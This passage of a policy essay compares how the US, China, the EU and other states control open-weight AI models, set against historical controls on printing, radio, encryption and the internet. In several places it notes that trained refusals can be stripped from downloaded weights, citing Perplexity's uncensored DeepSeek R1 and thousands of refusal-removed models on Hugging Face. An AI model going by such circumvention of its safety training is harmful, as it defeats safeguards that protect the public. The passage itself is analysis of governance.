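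MacCarthy thinks the enforcement problem is overstated. He opposes a general ban but wants to outlaw models that fail a safety assessment. He argues that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some people still obtain them, and that a ban covering hosting sites and cloud companies would push dangerous models into places that ordinary users avoid. Such a ban would help keep American businesses from depending on a Chinese supplier, since a little trouble and legal risk will deter most of them. It would be less effective against a criminal who wants the model for a cyberattack, because he is already taking a greater legal risk. It would also deprive law-abiding defenders of tools like the one Hugging Face used. MacCarthy accepts that US law cannot reach foreign facilities, and proposes working with China to deal with them.

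No official has proposed prosecuting individuals, the step that would most resemble the investigation of Philip Zimmermann over PGP. The only remaining way to reach private copies of model weights would be to search people's computers.

### Are weights speech?

Any of these measures except the procurement rules could be challenged in court. The First Amendment limits laws that restrict speech, especially those that require permission before publishing. The withdrawn *Bernstein* ruling protected source code, which programmers read to understand one another's ideas, but did not rule on machine-readable code.

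Its reasoning fits weights badly, because nobody wrote them and nobody can read a billion numbers as an argument. Weights work by controlling a computer, as the government said encryption programs did. But researchers study and publish weights to communicate what they have learned, and models use weights to produce text. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that this text is speech, and that treating it as conduct would let the government decide what AI may say. Even if that is right, a court could protect a model's answers as speech and still let the government regulate the weights as a machine.

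Even if a court accepted the argument about speech, it could still uphold the law. When a law regulates what something does rather than the ideas it expresses, courts usually ask whether the law serves an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A narrow rule against models that can build cyberattacks might pass that test, while a ban on every Chinese model would have more trouble.

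Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections either way. This is prudent, because a court could strike down a system without them in the first lawsuit. The Supreme Court set out the main requirements in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To stop a film, the censor must go to court and prove the case for doing so, and the court must rule promptly.

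A licence for weights on these lines would need published criteria, such as a model's score on specified tests of cyberattack or biological weapons skills, rather than an official's general view of national security. It would also need to exempt research papers and set a deadline for the decision. The 30 days in the June 2026 order suggest that a short deadline is practical. If the government missed it, the developer would be free to publish, and nobody could undo the release, a problem that film censors did not have. A court could extend the deadline for a model that had failed a test, but an unlimited extension would bring back the open-ended delay that the appeals court condemned in *Bernstein*.

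A ban based on Chinese origin might also violate Americans' right to receive foreign ideas. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court later upheld the TikTok law, but it relied on the danger that China would collect data about millions of Americans. That reasoning could cover a chatbot that Moonshot runs on its own computers. It is much weaker when an American company runs Kimi K3 on its own server, because the company can keep its data there.

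## Open-weight AI in China

Americans arguing over Kimi K3 assumed that Chinese companies would keep publishing their best models. They can do so only while their government allows it. The Communist Party deletes posts about protests and blocks foreign news sites, and Webster is certain that it could also stop a company from publishing weights. Yet it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. It could accept these releases because it controls AI services inside China much as it controls websites, and because the releases bring China benefits abroad.

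### Control over services

China's main rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers the public in China a service that produces text, images or other content, but not to companies and researchers who develop a model without offering it to that public. A provider must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. If the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. Although this is officially only a filing, regulators test the model and can delay its launch, so in practice it works more like licensing.

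A technical standard from February 2024 requires providers to keep at least 500 test questions that their model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system and history. Providers must show that the model refuses at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. A company therefore can't satisfy the regulator with a model that refuses to discuss politics at all.

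Like China's internet rules, these rules hold intermediaries responsible for content. They apply to public services rather than to model weights themselves, so a company that builds a public chatbot on an open-weight model must answer for what the chatbot writes. China has also blocked Hugging Face since 2023, so Chinese users mostly download models from domestic sites, which the state can regulate. The rules do not stop people from privately running models they have already downloaded.

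### Political limits in the weights

Developers meet the rules partly by training political limits into their models. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models in a study published in early 2026. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while the models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3 per cent. When the Chinese models answered, their answers were shorter and more often wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

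A model could pick up such habits from censored Chinese text, without any decision by its developer. But the Chinese models also withheld more information than the American ones when questioned in English, which suggests that deliberate training plays a part. The study predates Kimi K3 and includes some fairly old models, so its percentages may not apply to current models.

Anyone who has the weights can remove these limits. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model on about 300 topics that Chinese censors suppress, and published a version that discussed them freely. A determined person in China could run a model like this at home. Probably few people would go to that trouble to read about Tiananmen Square, so the limits work as what Roberts calls friction. Abroad, the unmodified models spread the party's version of events to users who don't think to change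 them.

### What China gains

DeepSeek's release in January 2025 showed that China was closer to the United States in AI than most foreigners, and probably many Chinese officials, had believed. Webster thinks that openness has continued to improve China's reputation, because Chinese companies appear to share their best work while American ones keep even their older models closed. Foreign companies have built Alibaba's Qwen models into their products, which may bring customers to Chinese cloud services. A famous release also helps a start-up attract investors and staff. Cheap open models make it harder for American companies to charge high prices.

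Publishing a model's weights also helps Chinese developers cope with the shortage of chips. American export controls limit how many advanced chips they can get, and they need them both to serve customers and to train their next models. If the weights are public, foreign hosting firms such as Umans can serve customers on their own chips.

The drawback is that Umans pays Moonshot nothing. Moonshot, and then Alibaba, have since sought a share of revenue from outside hosting firms. Webster himself describes the benefits so far as goodwill, exposure and perhaps a path to revenue. Nobody has reliably measured these benefits, but the political risk at home is small as long as the controls on services and platforms hold. Open-weight AI therefore poses an easier dictator's dilemma than the internet did.

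### Xi's speech and the July talks

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster concludes that the Chinese government had not yet decided how to balance development and security, and disagrees with some observers who thought China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risk. The phrase "open source and openness" comes from a 2017 government plan that predates large language models. Xi's next point was about security and controllability, and he ended by calling for better safeguards against losing control of AI. Chinese leaders have long insisted on both development and security, and the 2023 AI rules repeat the formula.

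Moonshot's release of Kimi K3's weights on July 27, ten days after the speech, supports him. But Reuters also reported in July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. An October Reuters story, published by AsiaOne as *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), mentioned those talks but did not say they had led to an order.

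### What the October draft would control

On October 16 China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest biomedicine and solar power. Companies would need a licence to export a restricted technology and could not export a prohibited one.

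Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the draft's annex item by item. A model would be restricted if it met any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on leading public tests at the time of export.

The first two thresholds are fixed, but the third changes with the state of the art, so even a small, efficient model would be subject to control if it were good enough. Kimi K3 would have met the second threshold with its 2.8 trillion parameters and the third with its ranking.

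The draft also restricts advanced AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The thresholds include breaking a task into at least 20 steps, running at least 60 agents at once and using at least 200 tools. It also restricts chip designs at 14 nanometres or below and the technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

Other items depend on a model's training data or the technology's purpose. A model trained on what China classes as "core data" could not leave the country, and one trained on the less sensitive "important data" would need a licence, whatever its size. The draft prohibits AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, and restricts AI technology for finding software flaws. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibited items also include agents that serve critical infrastructure,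 national defence or core government work.

For a restricted model, the way it goes abroad matters a great deal. The Ministry of Commerce's published answers to reporters (2026) distinguish these cases:

| How the model or technology reaches foreigners | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| They use it through an app, a website or another online service | Nothing, because this does not count as exporting the model's technology |
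| They run a lightweight version on their own devices | Nothing, for the same reason |
| It is already public through an open release or an academic paper | Nothing |
| A company newly publishes it as open source | A licence, which the ministry would grant automatically |
| A company installs it on its own cloud abroad | A licence, which could be automatic |
| A company installs it elsewhere abroad | An ordinary licence |

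The first row describes the reverse of what the US government did in June 2026, when it stopped foreigners from using two closed Anthropic models online but left open weights alone. China would leave online access unrestricted, since its companies can cut it off anyway, and concern itself with the weights.

The draft treats past and future open releases differently. Kimi K3 is already public, so it falls outside the controls. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (财新网, 2026) also draws this distinction, and notes that future open releases can get automatic licences. The ministry says exporters in such cases could in effect proceed as soon as they report. This resembles the notification rule the United States adopted for encryption source code in 2000. But the Chinese procedure would still require a licence, so officials could refuse a release before publication, when refusal can still be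 effective.

It is less clear what would happen to a general-purpose model that is very good at cyberattacks. The ministry describes the prohibited technology as AI-driven generation of malicious code, but does not say in its answers whether this includes general-purpose models that can write such code. If officials read the item broadly, they could stop a release without changing the list again.

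### Registration and what followed

Companies did not have to wait for the final list before facing a new duty. Since October 16 they have had to register on a ministry website before exporting any technology in the draft, and this will continue until the revised list takes effect. Registration covers four situations:

- An owner transfers the technology to someone abroad.
- An owner licenses it for use abroad.
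- A foreign party becomes the owner or controller of a technology held in China.
- The ministry specifically asks for registration.

The reporting duty also covers exports that were already under way. Companies must decide for themselves whether the draft covers their technology. They report who is exporting and receiving it, where it is going, what it is for and how much the deal is worth. These details suit a sale to a named customer better than an open release, which has no single recipient or price.

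DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, registered within a week. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (玉渊谭天, 2026), an article from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, announced this on October 23 and said that both had since released models openly and licensed them abroad. MiniMax made its own statement to the Hong Kong stock exchange the same day. Its registration covers some recent and forthcoming models, according to Cailian Press' *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (财联社, 2026). The founder of a start-up told Cailian that smaller companies had been cautious abroad because they had to guess where the limits lay, so a clear procedure might lead to more exports. He was unnamed and sells to foreign customers, but the argument is reasonable.

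The two registrations are weak evidence about what the state will permit in future. Registration is only a report to the state, and foreigners had been using DeepSeek's models for years, as *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out. The registrations do show that the state did not use the new procedure to delay two prominent companies. Zhipu also published the weights of GLM-5.3 within days of the draft, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

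Public consultation closed on November 15. Token Runner had found no amended draft or final list on the ministry's pages on October 28, and it is unclear whether the ministries have settled the text since. The most important open question is whether the final list keeps automatic licences for open releases.

### What might make Beijing stop open releases

Webster thinks dissidents' use of open models against the party is unlikely to trigger a ban, though many foreigners expect this to happen eventually. To organise people in China, a dissident has to reach them through platforms that verify identities and monitor posts. A model can help him write a leaflet but not distribute it anonymously. Webster adds that if discontent became too widespread for the police to handle, the party would be in danger with or without AI.

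He also argues that the most capable models need very expensive hardware. This is less persuasive, because a dissident does not need the most capable model, and smaller ones run on a laptop. The argument about distribution is stronger, because Chinese officials can delete a text from the platforms whether a person or an AI wrote it. The protests of 2022 did get past the censors, but a lack of good writing had never held protesters back.

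Webster considers cyberattacks a more plausible trigger. A Chinese open model could help criminals or foreign states attack China's own systems, and a disaster traced to one would damage the reputation that open releases had built. But he doubts that a high score on a hacking test would be enough. China was already vulnerable to American spies, who have strong models of their own. Other attackers also need skill and computing power, so a new model makes a difference only if someone has both, wants to attack China and has been held back by weaker models.

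Events since he wrote in August support that caution. He asked what Beijing would do if an open Chinese model became as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. By November, Zhipu's newest model roughly matched Mythos Preview at cyberattacks, according to the American developer that the congressional committees cited. Beijing had not stopped its release. Either officials judged the danger differently or they would only stop a model more capable than Mythos Preview.

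A biological weapon is another possible trigger. Webster suggests that even a laboratory demonstration that a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen might alarm China's leaders enough to act. They could still choose a narrower measure than ending open releases, such as making developers remove certain information from the training data or train the model to refuse. Removing the information would probably hold up better in an open model, because users can strip out trained refusals, as Perplexity did with political ones. But Webster is discussing what officials would consider sufficient, and they might accept a weak safeguard.

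China's lag behind the United States also gives its leaders a reason to wait before restricting releases. If the best Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones, a new danger will probably appear in an American model first, and Beijing can then block or modify Chinese releases. This works only if the Americans notice the danger and make it public, and if China stays behind. In September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, which may help with the first condition.

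The October draft fits Webster's ranking of the dangers. The ministry's explanation of the AI items mentions malicious code, critical infrastructure and "non-state actors", but not dissent or biological weapons. The Chinese government has been open about censoring AI services at home, so it had little reason to hide a political motive here, though governments do not always state their real fears.

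### Does the draft begin a closure?

Yuyuan Tantian published its article to answer what it said was a spreading suspicion among investors and foreign policy researchers that China was about to cut off AI exports. There are serious grounds for the suspicion. Before October a Chinese company could publish a leading model without telling the export authorities. Now it has to register, and under the draft it would need a licence. The ranking test targets the models that foreigners most want, and the July talks show that officials had already considered limiting access to them. The ministry could also easily make the automatic licence less automatic by taking longer to answer once companies are used to applying.

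China's internet controls offer some support for this view. The gateways that China required international internet traffic to use in 1996 later became the chokepoint for the Great Firewall. A licensing system for open weights could become a similar chokepoint, whatever its designers intend now.

Good evidence also suggests that the draft is not meant to end open releases. According to Yuyuan Tantian, officials began work on it in the first half of 2026, before Kimi K3's release and Xi's speech, so it was not a panicked reaction to either. Yuyuan Tantian also says that officials consulted leading companies and changed technical thresholds as the industry developed, and that AI companies can continue their commercial work "as usual" (translation quoted in Stan (2026), *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). This is a state-linked source defending state policy,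 but the text of the draft supports it. The draft offers open releases automatic licences, which a government that wanted to end them would be unlikely to do.

The draft therefore escalates state control by extending export control to technology that companies could previously publish without permission, but it does not yet end open release. It keeps the gains from openness while creating a way to stop a particular release. The first refusal or long delay of an open-release licence would be much stronger evidence of closure than the draft itself.

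### When a company closes its own model

A company may also stop publishing weights for its own reasons. Earlier in 2026, Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its online service. Webster thinks the most likely explanation is commercial. Alibaba runs a huge cloud business, so it has more computers to serve customers than a start-up does, and a customer who comes for Qwen may buy other services. By mid-August, Alibaba had resumed publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8.

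That reversal is hard to explain by a state order, especially as Alibaba was one of the companies in the reported July talks. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot also kept publishing during the year. An order to close the strongest models would probably have affected several companies around the same time, including start-ups with few chips, which lose the most by closing their models.

It may become harder to tell whether a company kept a model closed because of state pressure or for business reasons. If a company knows that officials dislike an open release, it can keep the model closed without a public order and give a business reason. Chinese websites already censor posts without waiting for orders. A single closed model from Alibaba would still be weak evidence of Beijing's policy, but if Moonshot or DeepSeek kept a model closed against its own commercial interest, that would be worth taking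 seriously.

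## Open-weight AI in Europe and other countries

The US and Chinese governments can stop companies in their own countries from publishing models, but most other governments have no leading developer to stop. Even Mistral, the French company best known in Europe for open models, is 6 to 12 months behind the leaders, according to *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission to the European Commission by the Brussels think tank CFG. These governments can regulate foreign models, block the services built on them, or run the published weights themselves.

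### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that makes a general-purpose model available in the EU, even if it only offers a download from abroad. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains which duties the Act waives for open models.

| Developer's duty | Closed model | Open model | Open model with "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
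| Give documentation to firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

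The waivers rest partly on the idea that a developer who publishes the weights and explains how to use them has already been fairly transparent. But weights reveal little about the training data, so the two duties that protect copyright holders remain.

Many open-weight models do not qualify for the waivers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) require a licence that lets anyone use, change and distribute the model for free. The licence may include proportionate safety restrictions. It may not ban commercial use, charge for use above a certain scale or, as Meta's Llama licences do, require firms with very many users to get a separate licence. Moonshot and Alibaba would therefore probably lose the waivers for any model whose licence requires hosting firms to share their revenue.

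The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in both the withdrawn American rule and China's October draft. A common way to estimate this number is to multiply the parameters the model uses for each fragment of text by the number of fragments in its training data, and then by six. DeepSeek's V3, the base of its famous January 2025 model, uses 37 billion parameters for each fragment and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the threshold. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is less capable than those.

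A developer may publish the weights of a model with systemic risk, but some of the duties don't suit such a release well. The developer will learn of many incidents only from the news and no longer has secret weights to protect from theft, so testing before release matters most.

The rules also leave a gap after release, because someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek's V3 that would be about 10²⁴ calculations, far more than it takes to remove a model's refusals. CFG counts thousands of models modified this way on Hugging Face, and their makers will usually have used less compute than the limit.

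### What the EU can enforce in December 2026

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking them until August 2, 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order their withdrawal, and fine developers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Yicai, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes the first formal requests, which the office sent to developers on August 24. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of the unit that evaluates models.

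Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply with the EU's rules for those models. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for many high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, to December 2027. National Law Review confirms that it did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models.

A withdrawal order cannot recall copies of an open-weight model, and a fine works only if the company has something to lose in Europe. Alibaba does, because it sells cloud services there and Siemens is building Qwen into its industrial software (Zhang 2026, *欧盟的“有条件需要”*). A Chinese start-up that only posts files online could ignore a fine more easily.

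A developer can also avoid the European market, at least formally. In 2024 Meta complained of unpredictable regulation and began refusing Europeans a licence for its Llama models that handle images. The files were still easy to find, so the refusal mainly affected companies that comply with licences.

### The demand for AI sovereignty

States that seek AI sovereignty want to run AI that they control. Almost no state can control every part of it, because the chips, minerals, data and engineers come from many countries. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the term for a range of strategies that let a country choose more independently. Governments want secure public services, local industry and models that handle their countries' languages well.

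The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted one government-backed AI project outside the United States and China in January 2023 and 184, in 67 countries, by the middle of 2026 (*Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View*, 2026). Most of these projects build data centres or buy chips.

A directive from Washington led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models in June 2026, showing foreign governments how quickly they could lose access to a closed model. At the G7 summit days later, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that American companies would lose value if they turned off access "like a light switch" (Newsday, 2026). The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, called the directive a step towards the "practical normalisation of access cut-offs" in *Dependence Day?* (2026). Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and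 Risk*, a memo from a workshop held that month, found that foreigners worried more about an American "kill switch" than about the dangerous abilities that had prompted the directive.

The directive's effect on behaviour is harder to show. The CNAS count ends in June, so nearly all the growth it records came before the directive. Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, fell from 55 to 33 per cent between January and June. Most of that period also came before the directive, and open models were already attracting customers because they were cheap. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that by October EU agencies were testing Chinese open-weight models on secure infrastructure. *EU eyes AI defense as it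 tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026) connects the tests with the EU's preparations against AI-assisted cyberattacks. The timing is consistent with a reaction to the June directive, but the agencies had other reasons to try the models.

### National models built on open weights

A government that downloads a model can adapt it to its own language. It can also keep the model if relations with the supplier's country break down, because downloaded copies cannot be recalled. States trying to suppress a model worry about this same irreversibility.

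Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter article by a co-author of the CNAS index, examines the 50 language-model projects in the index as of January 2026. At least 23 start from someone else's open model, most often Meta's Llama. Thirty-seven projects had published their own weights, and another six had promised to. Only three were clearly closed, in Brazil, Oman and Vietnam.

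Three programmes show how differently states can go about it:

- **Singapore** began its SEA-LION project in 2023 to serve Southeast Asian languages that foreign models handled poorly. In late 2025 it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen, with further training on regional languages. At 32 billion parameters, a compressed copy runs on a good laptop.
- **The United Arab Emirates** released K2-Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen 2.5, in September 2025. Months earlier it had announced Stargate UAE, a huge data centre project with American companies, so it was using both superpowers' technology.
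- **Switzerland** trained Apertus from scratch at its public universities and published the weights, code and training method. This avoids dependence on a foreign base model, but its largest version has 70 billion parameters, a small fraction of Kimi K3's.

Using a foreign open model still creates some dependence. CFG warns that Europe may replace its reliance on America with reliance on China, and Küsters, in *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models*, also thinks the choice of partner matters for security. Chatham House considers foreign open models much better for middle powers than foreign closed ones, but accepts that some dependence remains. The supplier of a closed model can cut off access to it, whereas Alibaba cannot disable the copy of Qwen inside SEA-LION, though it could stop publishing new versions. Several national projects had relied on Meta's Llama, and Meta has already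 declined to publish its newer Muse Spark model, partly because of the model's chemical and biological abilities.

Barczentewicz, in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, makes the best case against relying on open models alone. He was impressed by Zhipu's GLM 5.2, which he put five or six months behind the strongest American models. That may be close enough for office work, but in cybersecurity an attacker needs to find only one hole, so defenders who get a tool months late may already have been breached. He wants Europe to use open models for routine work and also to host so many American companies' computers that cutting Europe off would hurt Americans too. That would take years, and the US government might still accept the harm in a crisis. He is right about the delay, but a government cut off from the best closed model will be better off with an older open one than with nothing.

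### Blocks and device bans

Governments have blocked several chatbots, but on grounds that mostly concern the company's service and not the weights.

| Country | Measure | Ground | Effect on downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | EU data protection law | None |
| South Korea, February to April 2025 | New downloads of DeepSeek's app suspended | Personal data law | None |
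| Australia, February 2025 | Banned DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from government systems | Government security rules | Unclear on government systems, none elsewhere |
| Czech Republic, July 2025 | Banned DeepSeek's services in public administration | Cybersecurity warning | Exempted models run locally without contact with DeepSeek |
| Turkey, July 2025 | Court blocked some posts by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI | Insults to the president, the republic's founder and religious values | None |
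| Indonesia and Malaysia, January 2026 | Blocked Grok for two to three weeks | Sexual images of people without their consent | None |

The Czech exemption is the clearest sign that officials understood the difference between using DeepSeek's app and running the model themselves. The app sends whatever a user types to servers in China, where the state can demand it, while a copy of the model on a ministry's own server doesn't have to. A ministry might still worry about political bias or hidden flaws in the weights, but those are reasons to test the model.

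Grok's sexual images are a different kind of harm, because people can make similar ones at home with open image models. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, a popular service that made this easy, and restored it after the company promised safeguards. The EU has gone further and, since December 2, 2026, has banned AI systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists this as the Act's ninth prohibition. The ban also applies to open-source systems, and it should reach companies that sell "nudification" apps built on open models. But the Act's duties for users exclude personal, non-professional activity, so police would have to rely on ordinary criminal law against someone who makes such images privately on his own computer.

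### Autocracies other than China

Gulf rulers have promoted open models. Besides K2-Think, a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi has published its Falcon models since 2023, and Saudi Arabia built its Arabic model, ALLaM, on Llama. But Oman keeps its Moein model for internal government use. The Emirati government risks little by releasing weights because, like China's, it controls how texts spread. The country's telecom companies filter the web, and its laws punish people for spreading "rumours" online.

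Vietnam has a general AI law, in force since March 2026, that sorts AI systems by risk and requires companies to notify the science ministry of medium- and high-risk systems before use. Like the Chinese rules, this registration requirement applies more to systems in use than to files of weights. The closed Vietnamese project in the CNAS index is a pilot for public administration run by the state-owned telecom company Viettel.

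Russia has relied on domestic companies, which is easier because OpenAI and Anthropic do not serve the country. Russians need a VPN to use their chatbots even without a Russian ban. In November 2025 President Putin said that Russia could not accept critical dependence on foreign AI. The same month, state-controlled Sberbank published the weights of a GigaChat model with about 700 billion parameters. Yet T-Bank, another large Russian bank, built its T-Pro model on Qwen. The government has spent years trying to block foreign messaging apps, but it let T-Bank build on a foreign model, presumably because the bank could run it entirely inside Russia.

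US sanctions also keep Iran outside the American companies' markets. In March 2025 it unveiled a prototype of a national AI platform, which officials said would run on domestic infrastructure and keep working if the country lost its connection to the global internet. The announcement does not show that the platform worked during the long shutdown of 2026, but the plan fits the rest of Iran's policy. During a shutdown, offices and schools could keep using a chatbot on the domestic network. The state could record their questions, which it could not do if they ran an open-weight model on a private laptop.

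## What the cases share and where AI differs from them

Iran's planned chatbot would run on a state-controlled network, as its domestic internet does. Rulers have looked for such a point of control since the first print shops opened. The seven questions make it possible to compare the points of control they found and how well these worked for them.

| Case | Fear | Gain | Chokepoint | First measure | Cause of escalation | How far it worked | Cost |
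|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English press, 1538–1695 | Heresy, sedition | A domestic book trade | London print shops | Licensing | Religious and civil conflict | In quiet years, not in crises | A monopoly, expensive books |
| Catholic indexes | Protestantism | Venice's book exports | Printers, customs houses | Lists of banned books | Pressure from the pope | For decades in Italy | Much of Venice's output |
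| Soviet bloc | Foreign news, unrest | Research, reaching remote areas | Office copiers, but none for radio | Jamming, rules for machines | Unrest in allied states | Kept audiences and copying small | Thousands of jammers, slower research |
| US encryption | Unreadable foreign messages | Software exports, online trade | Software exporters | Pressure on researchers | Free programs such as PGP | Delayed ordinary users only | Lost sales, lasting weak keys |
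| China's internet | Organised protest | Growth, news of bad officials | Gateways, platforms | State gateways | Protests, popular new services | Mostly, except in 2022 | Censors' wages, isolated scientists |
| Shutdowns since 2011 | Protest, riot, war | Payments, jobs | Telecom companies | Often a block on one service | Protest or war | Cut traffic, but seldom clearly calmed unrest | Up to billions of dollars |
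| Open models, US | Cyberattacks, reliance on China | Cheap models, influence abroad | Chips, hosting sites, clouds | A licence rule that exempted open weights | Better hacking skills, Kimi K3 | Too early to judge | Delayed chip sales |
| Open models, China | Banned content, cyberattacks | Reputation, foreign customers | Public services, developers | Rules for services | No single shock | Services censored, releases continue | Paperwork, worse answers |

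### Six patterns and their exceptions

States usually start with the intermediaries between a technology's makers and its users. A guild or a telecom company is easier to find than its customers, has property to lose and can often gain something by helping. Where there was no intermediary, states targeted the signal, the machine or the person. The Soviet Union jammed foreign radio, Romania registered private typewriters, and the US Patent Office sent secrecy orders to individual inventors. Open-weight models have intermediaries that are easy to reach, such as hosting sites and cloud companies, but they also exist as private copies that are not.

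States tend to loosen controls on a technology that has economic value, but not to end them. Soviet institutes were allowed photocopiers but needed written permission to use them. The United States stopped requiring a licence to export encryption source code, but exporters still had to send a notice. Iran also loosened its long internet shutdown of 2026. By May, internet providers were selling packages called "Internet Pro", according to *Freedom on the Net 2026*, a VPN review site's summary of the annual Freedom House report. Venice is the main exception. It published most of Italy's books but still enforced the Roman Index, because it needed the pope's goodwill more than it needed the trade.

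States often escalate after a visible shock, but their plans often predate it. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) traces the American argument over Chinese models to Kimi K3's release. Yet the Commerce Department had already considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List in 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios. The release revived this shelved idea, but officials had still not adopted it by mid-October. Some of the most important steps followed no shock. China built its gateways in 1996, when hardly anyone there was online, and it began drafting its AI export list before Kimi K3 came out. A forecaster who watches only for crises will miss the earlier steps that give states the means to escalate.

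In *When Do Nondemocracies Legalize Online Information Control?*, Su (2025) uses data on many countries over time and finds that nondemocratic governments are particularly likely to pass restrictive internet laws when they have strong regulators and face a growing threat of street protests. Neither the threat nor the capacity alone seems to explain these laws fully.

Governments become suspicious of foreign products sooner than domestic ones, as they did with Lutheran books, Western radio and Chinese models. Foreign products have fewer domestic defenders, and officials can present them as a rival's weapons. But suspicion does not always lead to restriction, because a government can most easily command the firms within its reach. In 2026 the United States made Anthropic withdraw two American models while the Chinese model Kimi K3 stayed available to anyone. US encryption controls also applied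 to American products, because the aim was to keep foreigners from using those products.

Partial control is often enough when the aim is to keep something from most people. It also provokes less anger than an obvious block, which can backfire badly, as Nepal's ban on 26 platforms did. In *Censorship Chokepoints*, Zhang and Sastry (2025) distinguish "hard" chokepoints, where censors openly and permanently remove material, from "soft" ones, such as slowed connections and distraction, which they judge cheaper and harder to detect.

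The same leaky control can fail completely against a few determined people. In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) points out that the users whom American encryption rules failed to stop may have been the ones the security agencies feared most.

The last pattern, that controls end when enforcers or protected firms lose interest, fits the cases poorly. The Stationers' Company still wanted its monopoly in 1695, but Parliament ended it anyway. Software exporters had opposed the encryption rules for years before the government gave way, and Soviet jamming stopped because Gorbachev's aims had changed. In each case, someone with the power to end the control stopped thinking it was worthwhile. That is nearly true by definition, so it helps forecasters only if they can identify that person and the pressure on them beforehand. They could have done so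 for encryption, because a majority of the House had publicly sponsored a bill against the controls before the White House retreated.

### What regime type explains

Democracies and autocracies use many of the same tools. According to Zhang and Sastry, South Korea became the first country to require real names on certain websites in 2007. They also report that in 2015 it made telecom companies install a filtering app on phones sold to people under 19. Spanish internet providers blocked websites about the Catalan independence referendum in 2017. The Wire, an Indian news site, lists Lithuania, Panama and the United States among seven countries whose first recorded internet shutdown was in 2025.

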